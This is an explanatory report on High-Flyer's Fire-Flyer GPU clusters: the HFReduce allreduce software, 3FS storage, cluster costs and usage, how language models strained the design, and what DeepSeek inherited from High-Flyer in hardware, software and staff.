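High-Flyer wrote its own allreduce software, HFReduce, to get more out of the cheaper nodes. When each GPU has 400 megabytes of gradients to combine, HFReduce works as follows:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients into the server's main memory. It sends them in chunks, so the next step can begin before all 400 megabytes have arrived.
2. The CPU adds up the gradients of the eight GPUs, which leaves one set of 400 megabytes per node.
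3. The nodes exchange their sums over InfiniBand. They form a tree, in which each node adds its own sum to what it receives from below and passes the result up. The top node ends up with the total and sends it back down. HFReduce uses two such trees at once, to spread the work more evenly.
4. The CPU copies the total back to all eight GPUs.

Nvidia's standard library, NCCL, can instead pass the data around a ring of GPUs. With a large ring, almost 800 megabytes would enter and leave each GPU over PCIe, twice as much as with HFReduce. NCCL also uses some of the GPU's calculating units, which HFReduce leaves free for training by using separate copying circuits.

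An and colleagues tested both libraries on 16 to 1,440 GPUs. HFReduce reached at most 8.1 gigabytes per second, and NCCL at most 4.8. At the speeds they measured, the 400 megabytes would take 0.05 to 0.06 seconds with HFReduce and 0.08 to 0.25 seconds with NCCL.

Much of this gap is due to the servers. After consulting engineers at AMD and Nvidia, the team concluded that its AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. HFReduce avoids this slow route by sending data through main memory. NCCL would presumably have done better in Nvidia's own server, so the test doesn't show that HFReduce is generally the better library.

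HFReduce has its own bottleneck in main memory, which has to read or write each GPU's worth of data 24 times. The memory can handle about 320 gigabytes per second, which limits HFReduce to about 13.3 gigabytes per second. The team thought 12 was realistic but measured only a little over 8. The team attributes the shortfall to a pair of GPUs in each node that share one port into the CPU.

### Whether this software ran on Fire-Flyer 1

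High-Flyer names HFReduce and 3FS, its parallel file system, only in its account of Fire-Flyer 2. HFReduce existed by April 2022, when High-Flyer's platform guide described it as an allreduce tool designed for the cluster's compute nodes. Much of its advantage depends on PCIe servers with particular AMD processors. If Fire-Flyer 1 used more expensive servers with NVLink, as its cost per GPU might suggest, the team had less reason to write such a tool for it. Fire-Flyer 1 may have had an early version, but High-Flyer most likely developed the HFReduce in the 2024 paper for Fire-Flyer 2.

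3FS is more likely to have run on Fire-Flyer 1, since Tom's Hardware dates its use to at least 2019. Its basic design would also have suited almost any GPU cluster. File systems often keep recently read data in fast memory in case it is needed again. A training job reads its examples in random order and needs each one only once per pass, so 3FS largely omits this caching. On Fire-Flyer 2, it runs on 180 storage servers with 2,880 solid-state drives, which together can deliver 8 terabytes per second. Any 3FS installation on Fire-Flyer 1 was presumably much smaller.

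The first cluster may also have contributed experience, whatever happened to the code. In the December 2022 post on HaiScale, High-Flyer's training library, 小杞 wrote that the library drew on many years of High-Flyer AI's work on parallel training. The company was only about three years old, so those years must include Fire-Flyer 1. The phrase is promotional, but it's hard to see where else the team would have gained its first experience at this scale.

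### Cost, dates and use of the second cluster

High-Flyer says it spent one billion yuan building Fire-Flyer 2. In its entry for the following year, it says it connected several 800-port switches and doubled the cluster's capacity. The doubling matches the two zones in the engineering paper, so the first phase was probably a single zone of about 5,000 GPUs, and the second added the other.

The usage figures fit this reading. High-Flyer reports 56.74 million GPU-hours for the year of the expansion, apparently 2022. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have had 87.6 million available in a full year. At the reported occupancy of 96%, 56.74 million GPU-hours implies an average of about 6,750 installed GPUs. That would be the average if the cluster started the year with 5,000 and jumped to 10,000 around the end of August, though High-Flyer may well have added the nodes more gradually.

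The billion yuan may cover only the first phase of Fire-Flyer 2, since High-Flyer lists the sum before the expansion. In that case, the cluster cost about 200,000 yuan per GPU, slightly more than Fire-Flyer 1. Fire-Flyer 2 was much cheaper per GPU, at 100,000 yuan, only if the billion covered both phases.

Sources also disagree on when High-Flyer bought the GPUs. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a report by NSDPI at the University of Virginia, dates the purchase of all 10,000 to 2020. *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates it to 2021, the year An and colleagues give for construction.

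An order late in 2020 would fit with construction in 2021. In their August 2024 paper, An and colleagues thank their coworkers for four years of design, construction and operation, so planning probably began around 2020. But High-Flyer is unlikely to have bought all 10,000 cards that year if half of them went into use only in 2022. NSDPI also writes that the later model DeepSeek-V3 ran mainly on A100s, which contradicts DeepSeek's own account, so NSDPI's date for the purchase deserves little weight.

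Fire-Flyer 2 ran 1.35 million tasks in the year of the expansion, averaging 42 GPU-hours each, or about five hours on one eight-GPU node. A few very large tasks could be included in this average, but the typical task was evidently small, as the designers had expected. The scheduling software can interrupt a task, save its progress and resume it later, which helps keep GPUs from sitting idle between tasks.

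The idle time that High-Flyer gave to research support made up 27% of the GPU-hours. Since the cluster was almost fully occupied, "idle" presumably means hours that the firm didn't need for its own work. The other 41.4 million GPU-hours would keep about 4,700 GPUs running all year. High-Flyer doesn't say how it divided them between trading and other projects.

### How language models strained the design

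With large language models, engineers could no longer assume that one GPU would hold a whole model. According to An and colleagues, GPT-3 takes up close to a terabyte of GPU memory, as much as 25 of Fire-Flyer 2's cards have in total. Engineers can split such a model by giving each GPU a few of its layers (pipeline parallelism). They can also split each layer among several GPUs (tensor parallelism), but those GPUs then have to exchange partial results within every layer, far more often than they exchange gradients in data parallelism.

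Fire-Flyer 2 was badly equipped for this because its GPUs originally had no direct links. The designers had left room for NVLink bridges, and the team installed them once it needed to train language models. A bridge is as fast as the links in a DGX-A100, but it connects only two of a server's eight GPUs. The bridges also raised HFReduce's speed above 10 gigabytes per second, because each pair of GPUs could add up its gradients before sending them to main memory.

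With pipeline parallelism, all eight GPUs in a node might send their results through the shared network card at the same moment, so the team scheduled the work to stagger these transfers. With this change, going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the time for one training step of LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. The paper reports an efficiency of 91%, but its times give only 82%, since eight times as many GPUs would ideally take 8.0 seconds.

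For DeepSeekMoE-16B, one of DeepSeek's own models, the stated efficiencies do match the times. They are 93% on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640, measured against a run on 40. The upgraded cluster could therefore train models of this size reasonably well, but a job on 640 GPUs, only a fraction of the total, lost about a quarter of its potential speed.

The NVLink bridges made the cluster less reliable, as the team had feared when it first left them out. NVLink errors made up 5,521 of the 12,970 GPU errors logged in a year, or about 43%. Users' software caused many of the rest.

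For the next generation, the team planned to keep PCIe but give every GPU its own network card, as Nvidia's newer DGX servers do. They wanted the extra cards for mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of many smaller networks ("experts") and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, these models create heavy traffic in all directions between GPUs. The experiments on Fire-Flyer 1 had supported a design that suited the models of 2021, but part of that design was out of date within about three years.

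### What DeepSeek took over from High-Flyer

Fire-Flyer 1 can't have trained any of DeepSeek's models, since High-Flyer retired it more than a year before DeepSeek existed. Fire-Flyer 2 was still running when DeepSeek was founded. An and colleagues write that it supports the training of DeepSeek's language models, and they cite six papers, including those on DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeekMath. "Supports" could refer to smaller experiments as well as the main training runs. The timings for DeepSeekMoE-16B are firmer evidence that DeepSeek used the A100s, though they come from a speed test rather than a full training run.

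Much of the software also predates DeepSeek. HaiScale already used HFReduce for communication in 2022, and 小杞 recommended one of HaiScale's pipeline methods for models as large as GPT-3. In *hfai.checkpoint*, 小杞 described a tool that quickly saves and loads the state of a parallel training job, so that the job can restart from the last saved step. DeepSeek's 2024 paper describes a similar tool that typically saves every five minutes, so a hardware failure erases at most a few minutes' work.

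The people also overlapped. The DeepSeek paper includes special thanks to the system team of HFAiLab, the name under which High-Flyer AI published its software. It doesn't identify which members had worked on Fire-Flyer 1, but some probably had, since the two projects were only about a year apart.

High-Flyer also provided the money, because outside investors had little interest in a company without a business model, according to Patel and colleagues. They add that the two companies often share staff and GPUs, which makes it hard to separate High-Flyer's computing from DeepSeek's.

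### DeepSeek's later hardware

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the $6 million claim, on newer chips. In *DeepSeek paper offers new details on how it used 2,048 Nvidia chips*, Jiang quotes DeepSeek as saying that it used 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China after the United States restricted exports of its better chips. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, the chip it replaced, but has less bandwidth to communicate with other GPUs.

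DeepSeek's engineers therefore again had fast chips with comparatively slow connections. They attributed their low costs to designing the hardware and software together, as An and colleagues do for Fire-Flyer 2. NSDPI thinks DeepSeek probably applied the same efficiencies to its H800s. That seems likely for the general approach, but HFReduce solved a problem with a particular kind of server, so it may not have helped much on the H800 servers.

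DeepSeek's hardware also became far more expensive than either Fire-Flyer cluster. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and they were confident that it had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. The $29 million for Fire-Flyer 1 would be less than 2% of the $1.6 billion. But they assumed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, and the Chinese researchers and investors who met that same month thought the number was far smaller. If the researchers and investors were right, Fire-Flyer 1 would be a larger share of the total, though still a small one.

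More recently, DeepSeek has begun to use Chinese chips. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, its software for running finished models for users, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). By December, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, although DeepSeek had already stored most of the input from earlier requests. These figures are for answering users, so they don't show that DeepSeek trains its models on Huawei chips.

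According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that DeepSeek's engineers had suggested chip improvements to Nvidia's chief executive, and that their background in quantitative trading had taught them to get more performance out of hardware. This is weak evidence, because Lee runs a different company and was telling an anecdote. But it agrees with the engineering record, which shows the same team working around the limits of its servers well before DeepSeek existed.
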